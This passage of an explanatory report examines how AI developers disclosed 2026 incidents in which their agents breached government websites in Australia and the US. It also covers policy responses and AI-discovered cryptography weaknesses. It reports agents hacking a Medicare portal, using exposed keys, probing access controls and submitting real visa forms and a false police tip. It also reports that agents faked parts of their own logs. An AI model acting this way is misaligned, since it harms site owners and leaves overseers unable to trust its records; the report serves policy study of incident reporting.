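Still, the omission is easier to defend than the silence at the meetings. Services Australia had confirmed the flaw only the day before, and a public report could have led attackers to it. The government also wanted time. The tabled messages show its staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, and Albanese waited about five days after his office heard. OpenAI could have described the case without naming the country or the agency, but even that might have prompted awkward questions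 before the portal was safe.

### OpenAI's reason for waiting

OpenAI said it had wanted to give the government a full account once its investigation was complete. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company conceded it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Kwon likewise told a parliamentary committee on 6 October that OpenAI had wanted "to understand more of the facts".

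This would be a fair reason to wait in an ambiguous case. OpenAI was reviewing billions of agent runs, and some of what it found may have been harmless. At the Victorian Department of Health, for example, its agents used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics, and in late September OpenAI still could not tell whether outsiders were supposed to have access to that information. A company that warned officials about every odd log entry would waste a lot of their time.

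The Medicare case was much clearer, because the model had run commands on a server it had no permission to enter. Cyber reporting rules do not normally let a company wait until it has finished its investigation to report. India's six-hour deadline, for example, makes sense only if the first report can be incomplete. A 72-hour deadline like New York's, counted from 12 August, would have required OpenAI to report by 15 August.

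Developers can give notice early. Anthropic quickly notified its models' victims in July. Shortly before August, OpenAI also accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, long before it understood the details.

The delay also probably left the flaw open for all 29 days, since Services Australia could still confirm it on 15 September. Another AI agent or a human hacker could have found it in that time. To start fixing it, the agency needed to know only which page was affected and roughly how the model had got in. OpenAI eventually explained this in five paragraphs, most of which it probably could have written in August.

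The email did not give a complete account, despite the delay. It conflicted with OpenAI's later statement about credentials, and officials still needed a briefing to understand what had happened.

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information". He attributed the mistake to the "novelty of this situation". It was new for an agent to hack a government while looking up drug spending, but the need to tell a server's owner about a break-in was already familiar.

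### The apology and the promises

OpenAI apologised on 29 September, writing, "We are sorry and working to do better in the future." It also gave details of activity at three other Australian bodies: the Victorian health department, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the health institute that the agent had tried before Medicare. At the crime bureau, a model using a public mapping tool had received internal configuration data and logs. By the October hearing, the confirmed total had risen to at least five federal and state websites.

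The 84 days apply only to Services Australia. An OpenAI spokesperson said it had "notified the organizations" but gave no dates for the others (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI decided that its agents' activity at the health institute did not meet its threshold for disclosure, because it "seemed consistent with public access", although the company acknowledged that agents had tried to bypass the institute's access controls. A government would probably want to know about a failed attempt to break into its website, especially since the agent in this case later broke into another.

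OpenAI promised to set up an Australian task force to help prevent future attacks (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). It also promised to send Kwon to the parliamentary inquiry (SBS News, *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites*, 2026) and to work with Australia on how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. Altman did not attend the hearing (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Kwon's commitments at the hearing included immediate incident reporting, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*.

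OpenAI had commercial reasons to repair relations with Australia. The country's land and renewable energy make it attractive for AI data centres, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026), and the breach had brought more scrutiny of data centre approvals.

OpenAI's most useful change was to block live internet access in the research environments involved and give its models saved copies of web pages instead. An agent that can reach only a saved copy cannot break into the real site. OpenAI also said that its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare intrusion and alerted staff urgently. Outsiders cannot inspect these systems, but public traces of agent activity allow a partial check. Transluce found suspected activity by OpenAI's agents as late as 16 September, and it is unclear whether the block was in place by then.

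The promise of immediate reporting is harder to assess, because "immediate" could mean within an hour or within a week, and the period could start at the first suspicion or at the end of an investigation. The definition matters to other governments too. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents. More notices were likely, because it was still spending more than $500,000 a day on a review of about 50 petabytes of data.

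Anthropic gave evidence at the same hearing. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, said the company had looked for unauthorised activity on Australian government systems and found none. Both companies told the committee they would welcome mandatory reporting.

### The review and the criminal law

When Albanese announced the breach, he said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies had missed the intrusion. The government set up a taskforce and a "rapid review" led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, dated 24 September, asked for recommendations on AI companies' duty to notify the government, on how agencies pass information to each other, and on whether existing offences and penalties were adequate. By 29 September the government had also told departments to urgently review the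 security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

The review was not independent, because Services Australia and the Australian Signals Directorate both worked on it and their own performance was in question. The government released 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted them all, but withheld the findings. Albanese suggested that this was for national security reasons. Marles said the report showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections". His claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that the government learned of the intrusion only from the intruder's developer, and the public cannot check his summary against the report.

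The government has not said publicly whether OpenAI broke the law. In November a reporter asked Albanese whether the company had avoided charges because it had not technically committed an offence, and he did not answer directly (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)). Several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution. The obvious difficulty is intent, since hacking laws usually target people who mean to gain access, and OpenAI maintains that it did not intend the intrusion. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

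The review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence to deal with this problem. A company would be guilty if its model engaged in harmful conduct and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company wanted the model to hack a website.

Such an offence would give developers a stronger reason to control their agents, but it could also discourage them from looking for past incidents. OpenAI found this intrusion by searching its own records, and the government might never have found it. If a company expected to be prosecuted, its lawyers might advise against a thorough search. Parliament could reduce this risk by treating a prompt report as evidence in the company's favour and punishing concealment more severely than the original failure.

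### What a reporting law would need to fix

Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reported that the third recommendation was for the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including of misaligned behaviour and "agentic cyber incidents". Accepting that recommendation does not create a duty to report. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted that the proposals contained no reporting rule or start date.

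Ministers went further the same day and announced plans for an AI safety regulator, which The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026) also reported. The regulator would be able to penalise companies that did not "rapidly" notify the government of cyber incidents or did not allow independent checks of their models by the AI Safety Institute. New AI laws are due to start in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026).

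A law that follows the wording of the recommendation would probably cover a repeat of the Medicare breach. It would not require an injury, so it would be broader than California's SB 53. But parliament would have to define "rapidly" and decide when the notice period begins. If it began at the end of a company's investigation, OpenAI's 29 days of silence might be legal.

A deadline for companies would also not shorten the government's own nine-day delay. To do that, Australia needs an office that reads reports at any hour and passes them on. If OpenAI had written to such an office on 12 August and the office had alerted the prime minister's staff a day later, the staff would have known 37 days earlier.

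## Autumn 2026: incidents on US government systems and Washington's demand to be told

On 25 September 2026, the same week Australia announced the Medicare breach, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used several US government websites in unexpected ways. They had read public information on Securities and Exchange Commission sites and data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of a compromise or a vulnerability, according to Ortutay.

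On the same day, Transluce, the outside lab that had traced earlier agent activity, reported a more serious incident, in which agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried unsuccessfully to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models the next day, which suggests that it took the wider problem seriously.

Three days later Transluce told the Canadian government about a series of crude hacking attempts on Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June, 123 and 111 days earlier. Transluce would not confidently attribute them to OpenAI, although the tactics resembled those of agents it had linked to the company at about the same time. The government said there was no sign that its systems were compromised, and OpenAI said it had given officials an initial briefing. The first known notice came from Transluce, a lab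 with no access to any developer's logs. If the agents belonged to another company, that company has not said so.

### Twenty visa applications and a false tip

Anthropic itself told the government about its cases that autumn. On 8 October it informed the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 applications for non-immigrant visas through a public form on the department's website. A department official said that staff had processed none of the applications and that the model had not compromised any agency system (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

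Anthropic had told the model to fill out a practice copy of the form. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's live site and submitted it there. The applications were incomplete.

In a separate exercise, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for random web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of them. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. If it had, it could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person before Anthropic found it in late September.

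| Site | Event in 2026 | Developer learned | Government told | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC and Census Bureau | No date reported | No date reported | No date reported | 25 September, from OpenAI |
| Education Department's civil rights office | No date reported | No date reported | No date reported | 25 September, from Transluce |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Developer not established | 28 September, by Transluce | 28 September, from Transluce |
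| State Department visa form | May (one) and August (19) | Late September | 8 October, by Anthropic | 9 October |
| Philadelphia police tip form | 18 July | Late September | Early October, by Anthropic | 9 October, from Anthropic |

*报道：Anthropic“欺诈性”使用政府系统，迫使白宫出台AI报告强制令*, 华尔街见闻's Chinese summary of an Axios report, dates the visa applications to late September. If "late September" means the last ten days of the month, Anthropic took between 8 and 17 days to tell the State Department. That is faster than OpenAI, which took at least 29 days in the Medicare case, but slower than Anthropic was in July, when it began notifying its models' victims three days after discovery.

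Detection took much longer. The August applications went to the department 38 to 68 days before Anthropic's notice, and the May application at least 130 days before. Philadelphia police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip. Anthropic took 65 to 74 days to find the tip, so most of the delay came from a failure of monitoring.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a White House safety accord on 29 September, at about the time the company discovered the applications. The public record does not show whether he knew about them when he signed. On 6 October Anthropic's head of safeguards told Australia's parliament that the company had found no unauthorised activity on Australian government systems. That answer concerned only Australia, but by then Anthropic knew about the American applications and had not yet told the State Department.

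### What Anthropic told the government and what it published

The State Department learned which form the model had used, how many applications it had submitted and in which months. In its public report of 9 October, Anthropic confirmed several incidents but did not name the State Department. According to Ortutay's summary, the report described a model that submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping first. The public learned the department's name and the number of applications from officials.

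The administration and Anthropic also described the incidents differently. The administration called them unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems, while Anthropic's account makes them sound like a missed step in a procedure. "Fraudulent" normally implies an intention to deceive, and nobody has shown that anyone at Anthropic had one. Both descriptions are compatible with the known facts.

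Anthropic had little security reason to leave out the department's name, because the model had found no secret way in and anyone can open a public form. It may have wanted to let the department make its own announcement. Anthropic rightly told the affected agency before the public, though only a day earlier.

There may be other incidents that have not been made public. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes The New York Times as reporting that Anthropic's agents "tried to gain access to a range of government websites", but neither account of the visa forms above names the other websites.

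Anthropic has since revised how it evaluates models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), and said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

### The accord of 29 September

The accord that Amodei signed was the White House's first response to the summer's incidents. The other five signatories were the chief executives of Google and Meta, OpenAI's president, Elon Musk for xAI, and the head of Nvidia; Microsoft did not sign.

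*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. A company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, and should ensure that the models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that the controls work. A committee of independent board members should receive reports from everyone involved and see that problems get fixed.

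None of these layers involves telling a government about an incident. Reports go to the company's own board, and OpenAI's report of its 2023 breach went no further than that. The accord also created no legal requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, though the text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

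### A demand without a penalty

Ten days later the administration took a much harder line. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, published a statement from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump had formed in late September. Its leaders said that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm, which they called a critical national security obligation. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the directive a rare effort by this administration to exert more power over AI developers.

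The statement seems to have little legal force of its own. Aydogan notes that it gave no enforcement mechanism or penalty. A task force cannot normally create a punishable duty by announcing one. President Biden's reporting requirement at least relied on an existing statute, the Defense Production Act. The new force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

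The demand was also too vague to enforce fairly. "Immediately" was as open to interpretation as in OpenAI's promise to Australia, and an "incident involving a model" could be anything from a break-in to a wrong answer. On 9 October nobody had yet been assigned to receive the reports. Six days later the force gave that job to Emil Michael, a Pentagon official and one of its vice chairs. His system is meant to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

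A company would still be unwise to ignore the statement. The force's chairman, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence, and another leader, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can take companies to court over unfair or deceptive practices. Earlier in the year the administration had imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models and persuaded developers to consider withholding other models from Britain's testers. Stan quotes the leaders' warning that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated. The administration can also choose whose products to buy, and a company with government business may not want to risk losing it by reporting late.

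Such pressure may produce reports, but it is a poor substitute for a rule. It works best on companies that need the administration's favour, and officials can apply it unevenly. Anthropic gave notice only after a delay, for example, yet no penalty has been reported. A company considering a similar disclosure cannot tell whether officials forgave the delay, accepted it as reasonable or had no power to act.

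The force has until about 12 February 2027, 120 days after its first meeting, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers, part of which will cover "model control and accountability".

### The joint guidance of October 2026

The day after that meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published joint guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. It defines some of the terms that the force's demand left undefined, but it is a separate document and is voluntary.

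NIST, NSA and CISA classify an event as a control incident only if it involves "significant uninstructed actions" that break the operator's explicit or implicit limits. Those limits must serve to define the task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If an agent obeys instructions that a hacker hid in a web page, the agencies do not treat the agent's action as the primary cause of a control incident.

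The incident doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company or involve hacking. The agencies' examples include agents that operate physical machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without authorisation.

A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Hoefer explains that near-misses are worth collecting because they can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, not just what failed in one accident. The table applies the definitions to several cases, which the agencies have not classified themselves.

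| Case | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| A model submits real visa forms instead of practice ones | Control incident |
| An agent tries to hack a government site during ordinary research and fails | Control incident, because the attempt itself exceeded the task |
| An agent reads public census data in an unexpected way | Unclear; it depends on whether the agent broke a significant limit |
| A test environment is connected to the internet by mistake, but no agent uses the connection | Near-miss |
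| A customer tricks a model into helping with a cyberattack | Misuse |
| A hacker copies files from a developer's network | Cybersecurity incident |

The Philadelphia tip is harder to classify. Anthropic had told the model to carry out tasks on random web pages, and filling in a form is an ordinary task. The instructions probably implicitly ruled out lying to the police, but a company that wanted to avoid reporting could argue that the model had done as it was told. The word "significant" is similarly open to argument, and the agencies list severity scores as future work.

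The ten practices follow the course of an incident: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. In the reporting stage, the agencies treat telling affected parties, the government and the public as separate steps. The visa forms incident affected a federal department, so telling the affected party also meant telling the federal government. In the case of the false tip, telling Philadelphia's police would not have informed federal officials, who had more use for the general pattern than for the police's immediate need to know that the tip was false. According to Hoefer, the guidance creates channels for companies to report incidents and near-misses to the three agencies.

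Some of the earlier practices determine whether a company will have anything accurate to report. The agencies recommend drills that include reporting, and a channel for affected outsiders to reach the developer. Hugging Face could have used such a channel in July if it had known whose agents were attacking it. The agencies also ask companies to preserve evidence, work out the root cause and keep logs that agents cannot tamper with. OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own logs that summer.

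The agencies warn against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. According to Johnson, METR's president told Congress in October that leading developers relied almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because there was too much data for people to read. Following the agencies' advice would therefore require a significant change in practice.

Within a week, the administration had called notification an obligation and listed it as a voluntary practice, which could reasonably confuse a developer reading both documents. The two also differ in scope. Michael's system is meant to include breaches and jailbreaks, while the guidance concentrates on agents that exceed their limits. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from early November, still listed information sharing and clearer responsibilities among the areas for future work.

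### Protecting companies that report

In mid-November the force tried giving companies an incentive to report. At a closed White House meeting, officials urged federal agencies to limit, for at least the next 12 months, the regulatory liability of AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. They thought the agencies' existing standards for taking action might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information. The request was a recommendation, so each agency would have to decide how to respond. This account comes from *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post by the AI software company Emergent.

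The argument for relief starts from the fact that often only the developer can see an incident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an incident brings a $10 million penalty whether the company reports it or an outsider exposes it, and that the chance of exposure is one in five. Staying silent then costs the company $2 million on average, while reporting costs $10 million, so a company that cares only about money will stay silent.

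The government can change that calculation by reducing the penalty to less than $2 million for a company that reports, which is the direction the force chose. It can instead raise the penalty for concealment above $50 million, so that concealment costs a company more than $10 million on average.

The first method arguably rewards negligence. If a company that reports an incident pays only $1 million, the incident costs it half as much as silence did before, so the company has less reason to spend money on preventing the next one. The second method avoids this problem because an incident still costs the full $10 million.

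But a heavy penalty for concealment also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. A company that never searches its logs has concealed nothing, so it faces an average cost of $2 million, while one that searches, finds the incident and reports it pays $10 million. With relief, searching and reporting costs $1 million, which is cheaper than not searching. This matters in practice because Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, as did OpenAI in the Medicare case.

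Neither method is enough by itself. A sensible rule would combine them, as Australia could do with its proposed offence, but keep full penalties for reckless conduct or repeated failures. It would also make it an offence for companies not to monitor their agents. Emergent mentions no conditions on how careful a company had been or how quickly it reported, and without them the objection about negligence is strong.

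The relief might also be too narrow to reassure a company's lawyers. A federal agency can promise not to penalise a company, but it generally cannot stop a state attorney general, a foreign government or an injured person from suing. Hoefer points out that a candid report sets out what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. Those facts help prevent the next incident, but they are also what a plaintiff would most want. The 12-month limit is another worry, because a lawsuit or an investigation can easily outlast it.

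### Lessons from aviation and cybersecurity

Aviation is the usual model for this bargain. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, which does not regulate them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

The comparison with aviation is limited because air traffic controllers, radar and other crews also monitor a flight, so a pilot who stays silent risks somebody else reporting the mistake. An AI developer often faces no such risk. Serious air accidents also lead to an official investigation whether or not anyone reports voluntarily, and AI had no equivalent in 2026. Much of the aviation system's success depends on this outside observation, which copying its leniency alone would not reproduce.

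Researchers have also proposed borrowing the stricter parts. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so that the agency could coordinate an emergency response if necessary. The agency could then obtain the information it needed for its investigation, and could require developers to strengthen their security. According to Hoefer, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, recommends extending reporting to near-misses and finding ways to encourage candid, early reports.

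Cybersecurity is a less encouraging precedent. The US government relied on voluntary reports for years, until major attacks such as those on SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline persuaded Congress to pass a law in 2022. The law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, as SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) explains. It also restricts the use of these reports in enforcement and lawsuits against the companies that file them. The force has also offered protection for reports, but has left reporting voluntary.

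CISA missed its statutory deadline for the detailed rule needed to put the duty into effect, and then aimed to finish by September 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule was still awaiting White House review in November. If an AI reporting law took as long, companies could still be deciding for themselves in 2030 whether to report incidents.

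### Auditors by 31 December

In early December the administration put dates on the September accord. The six signatories agreed to the following timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, takes from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
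- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. According to Johnson, critics already complain that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established security firms. An auditor also has a reason not to offend a company that selects and pays it.

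A good auditor could still make it riskier for a company to stay silent about an incident. An auditor that checks logs as well as written policies may find incidents that the company missed or chose to ignore, which would raise the chance of exposure in the calculation above. But under the accord, the auditor's findings go to the board, and the published timetable sets no deadline for telling a government about an incident.

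Congress had not passed a law making the force's demand binding. Johnson links to coverage of a bill that would create a federal body to investigate hacks carried out by AI. Such a body would help officials establish the facts of a case like Hugging Face, where the victim had already raised the alarm. Investigators would also need a law requiring developers to tell them about incidents that only the developer can see, such as a form submitted to the wrong website.

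## Dangerous capabilities that governments heard about first

A developer may also learn that a model can do something dangerous before the model has harmed anyone. In spring 2026, for example, Anthropic briefed officials on the hacking abilities of Mythos, which gave them time to prepare for attackers with similar tools.

By the end of the year, developers' unreleased models had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, a more serious ability than earlier ones. The US government knew about this before the public did.

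### Two discoveries in one week

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. Large quantum computers could break much of the cryptography in use today. Nobody has built one yet, but NIST has published standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist them. Governments were already telling organisations to switch to it.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published AI-generated results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of the new standards. The most prominent result was a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer. Anthropic had shown the results on 16 November to several outside cryptographers, who formed a panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), also published on 30 November, concludes that the attack would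 take vastly more computation against the current US standards than the best known attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to keep switching to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems much more easily.

NIST (2026) announced on 3 December that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its standards. Anthropic said the results had lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattice those standards use. The two positions are compatible because NIST was describing the standards' current security, while Anthropic was considering the longer term.

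The second discovery became public on 2 December, when the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to this cryptography, and did not name it or the companies. The NSA separately told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to the new standards. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, called such a warning "quite rare" (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

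*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that it was at first unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's papers. A day later, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's published research (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

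In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers.

| | Lattice results | Weaknesses in cryptography now in use |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
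| Discovery date | Not disclosed | Withheld |
| Told before the public | Cryptographers on 16 November; the US government, date not disclosed | The US government, "promptly"; Britain, through the US |
| Public learned | 30 November, from Anthropic | 2 December, from US agencies |
| Details | Published | Withheld |

### How coordinated disclosure works

Security researchers customarily handle dangerous flaws through coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program first tells the people who can fix it, usually the program's maker, and agrees to stay silent for a limited time. The maker then prepares a fix and sends it to users before anyone publishes the details. The deadline matters because a maker who can count on silence may never fix the flaw.

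Anthropic followed a similar pattern with the lattice results. Outside experts had two weeks to check the claims, the government also heard about them before publication, and an independent assessment was available the day the papers were published.

Rumours still spread before the review group released its findings. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms*, recounts that *Nature* published a story on 26 November speculating about a devastating breakthrough. A cryptic social media post then pointed people to the group's new website, which listed eminent cryptographers and promised a statement. Many took the panel's existence as evidence of a catastrophe. Knodel argues that "sometimes responsible communication means waiting to communicate", and that everyone should have waited for the findings.

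That is sound advice about the lattice papers, which did not justify the panic, but it is harder to follow when officials confirm a real weakness and refuse to describe it. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, called the disclosure process "messy and confusing" and reported that the lack of detail had fed fears that banks and major parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. The agencies could have prevented some of this on 2 December with one sentence saying that they did not mean Anthropic's papers. Whitehouse said so the next day without revealing anything an attacker could use.

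The unpublished weaknesses don't fit the usual procedure well because they are in the mathematics itself, so no single maker can send out a fix. Every bank, ministry and software company that relies on the affected cryptography has to replace it, which takes years. An order that President Trump signed in June gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems, and Britain wants its highest-priority systems moved by the end of 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic now aim to finish their own migration in the first half of 2027. They could hardly keep the existence of the problem secret for that long, and waiting is also risky. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, and stronger encryption won't protect anything already copied.

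The government compromised by announcing the problem and its remedy but withholding the details. This works better than it would for most flaws, because an organisation can adopt the new standards without knowing what is wrong with the old cryptography. But it gives organisations little help in deciding which systems to replace first. A hospital that can replace only a tenth of its systems this year would want to know which ones are most exposed.

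### When the first recipient is an intelligence agency

The NSA spies as well as defends, so it has reasons to want a weakness in widely used cryptography fixed at home and left alone abroad. Whoever hears about a flaw first normally has no reason to want it left unfixed.

The NSA's conduct so far is somewhat reassuring, because an agency that wanted to exploit the weaknesses quietly would not have told the world to replace its cryptography faster. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected. The companies had also told CAISSI, the American testing institute, which has no spying role, about the weaknesses. The NSA could still use them against countries that are slow to switch, and outsiders would probably not find out.

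A company still has practical reasons to tell the NSA. VandeHei describes it as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. A company that wanted to avoid intelligence agencies would struggle to find another office that could assess the discovery and keep it secret.

The companies' statement mentions telling only the US government. Whitehouse said that Britain had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and that questions about who had made it were "for NSA". A country without Britain's close intelligence ties to America may have learned of the problem from the public warning on 2 December, which did not show which of its systems were at risk.

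Telling every government would be worse, though, because their codebreakers would also learn of the weakness. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and said it would remain "the domain of national security". If he is right, the most likely attackers are states. By contrast, when OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, Australia had an obvious claim to be told, and telling it put nobody else in danger.

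A panel of independent cryptographers, like those who assessed the lattice papers, could reduce the dependence on the NSA by reviewing the unpublished weaknesses in confidence and publishing only a judgment of how urgent they are. Nobody has published such an assessment. For now, the public has to rely on statements from two companies, which would prefer not to cause a panic, and from intelligence and security agencies that may have uses for the unpublished weaknesses.

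### The request to pause

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. Faisal (2026) summarises the story in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, and writes that the request came weeks earlier, before the rumours began. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request by 4 December.

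VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. Anthropic published its lattice papers after the request, but this does not show that it refused, because it may have already finished that work and the government had seen the results. The joint statement does not mention the request or announce a pause.

One fear among intelligence officials, according to VandeHei, was that China might steal the research. This worry is reasonable because a mathematical method can fit in a short document, which is much easier to copy than a model's weights. The hacker who entered OpenAI's staff forum in 2023 took written discussions of this sort.

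Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that caution in disclosing discoveries shouldn't mean slowing down discovery itself. She welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and considers it essential to disclose dangerous findings responsibly, especially when defenders need time to respond. But she argues that cryptography is strong because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of companies. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. This gives her a commercial interest in the field, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

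OpenAI and Anthropic cited her article the next day and added that "American labs are not the only research labs". They have a stake in this too, since a pause would stop them from doing research that their competitors could continue.

The disagreement is largely about how soon somebody else would find the same weaknesses. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that a third with similar models could too. If foreign developers are only months behind, a pause would delay them by only months, while replacing the cryptography takes years. A pause would still help if the companies' security is poor, because stolen research would save a rival the work of making the discovery, but better security addresses that danger more directly. The companies say they have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and begun strengthening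 safeguards so that their models will not help develop new attacks.

### Why these notices came early

VandeHei writes that the companies had been talking privately with the administration since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. If the talks began before summer ended on 22 September, officials had at least ten weeks' notice before the public warning. Officials may have heard at first about general progress and only later about specific weaknesses.

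The companies say they reported the weaknesses themselves "promptly", but they are withholding their "exact discovery timelines", so nobody outside can calculate how long they took to tell the government. It is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing the month in which the government was told, though an exact discovery date might conceivably tell a rival something about the methods.

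In the Medicare case, OpenAI waited at least 29 days to tell Australia, but both OpenAI and Anthropic consulted the US government closely on what to disclose about cryptography and when. Part of the reason is surely that a weakness in the internet's cryptography could affect far more people than an intrusion into a statistics portal.

Companies also had less reason to hide these findings than to hide their own failures. Finding a weakness that human experts had missed shows customers and investors how capable a model is. The company gets almost no blame, because the weaknesses "have always existed", as the joint statement points out. A company whose agent breaks into a server, however, has caused the problem it must report.

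The companies also needed help, because they can replace the cryptography in their own systems but not in the banks, telephone networks and government offices they deal with. Official warnings can persuade those organisations to act when a company's blog post cannot. VandeHei reports that all three companies considered the NSA's warning and guidance good news. On the day of the warning, eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, issued a statement supporting it. In the earlier security breaches, too, companies told the people whose help they needed.

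Pressure from Washington is a weaker explanation. The White House's Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure only in October, after the private talks had begun, and its demand covered incidents rather than dangerous capabilities.

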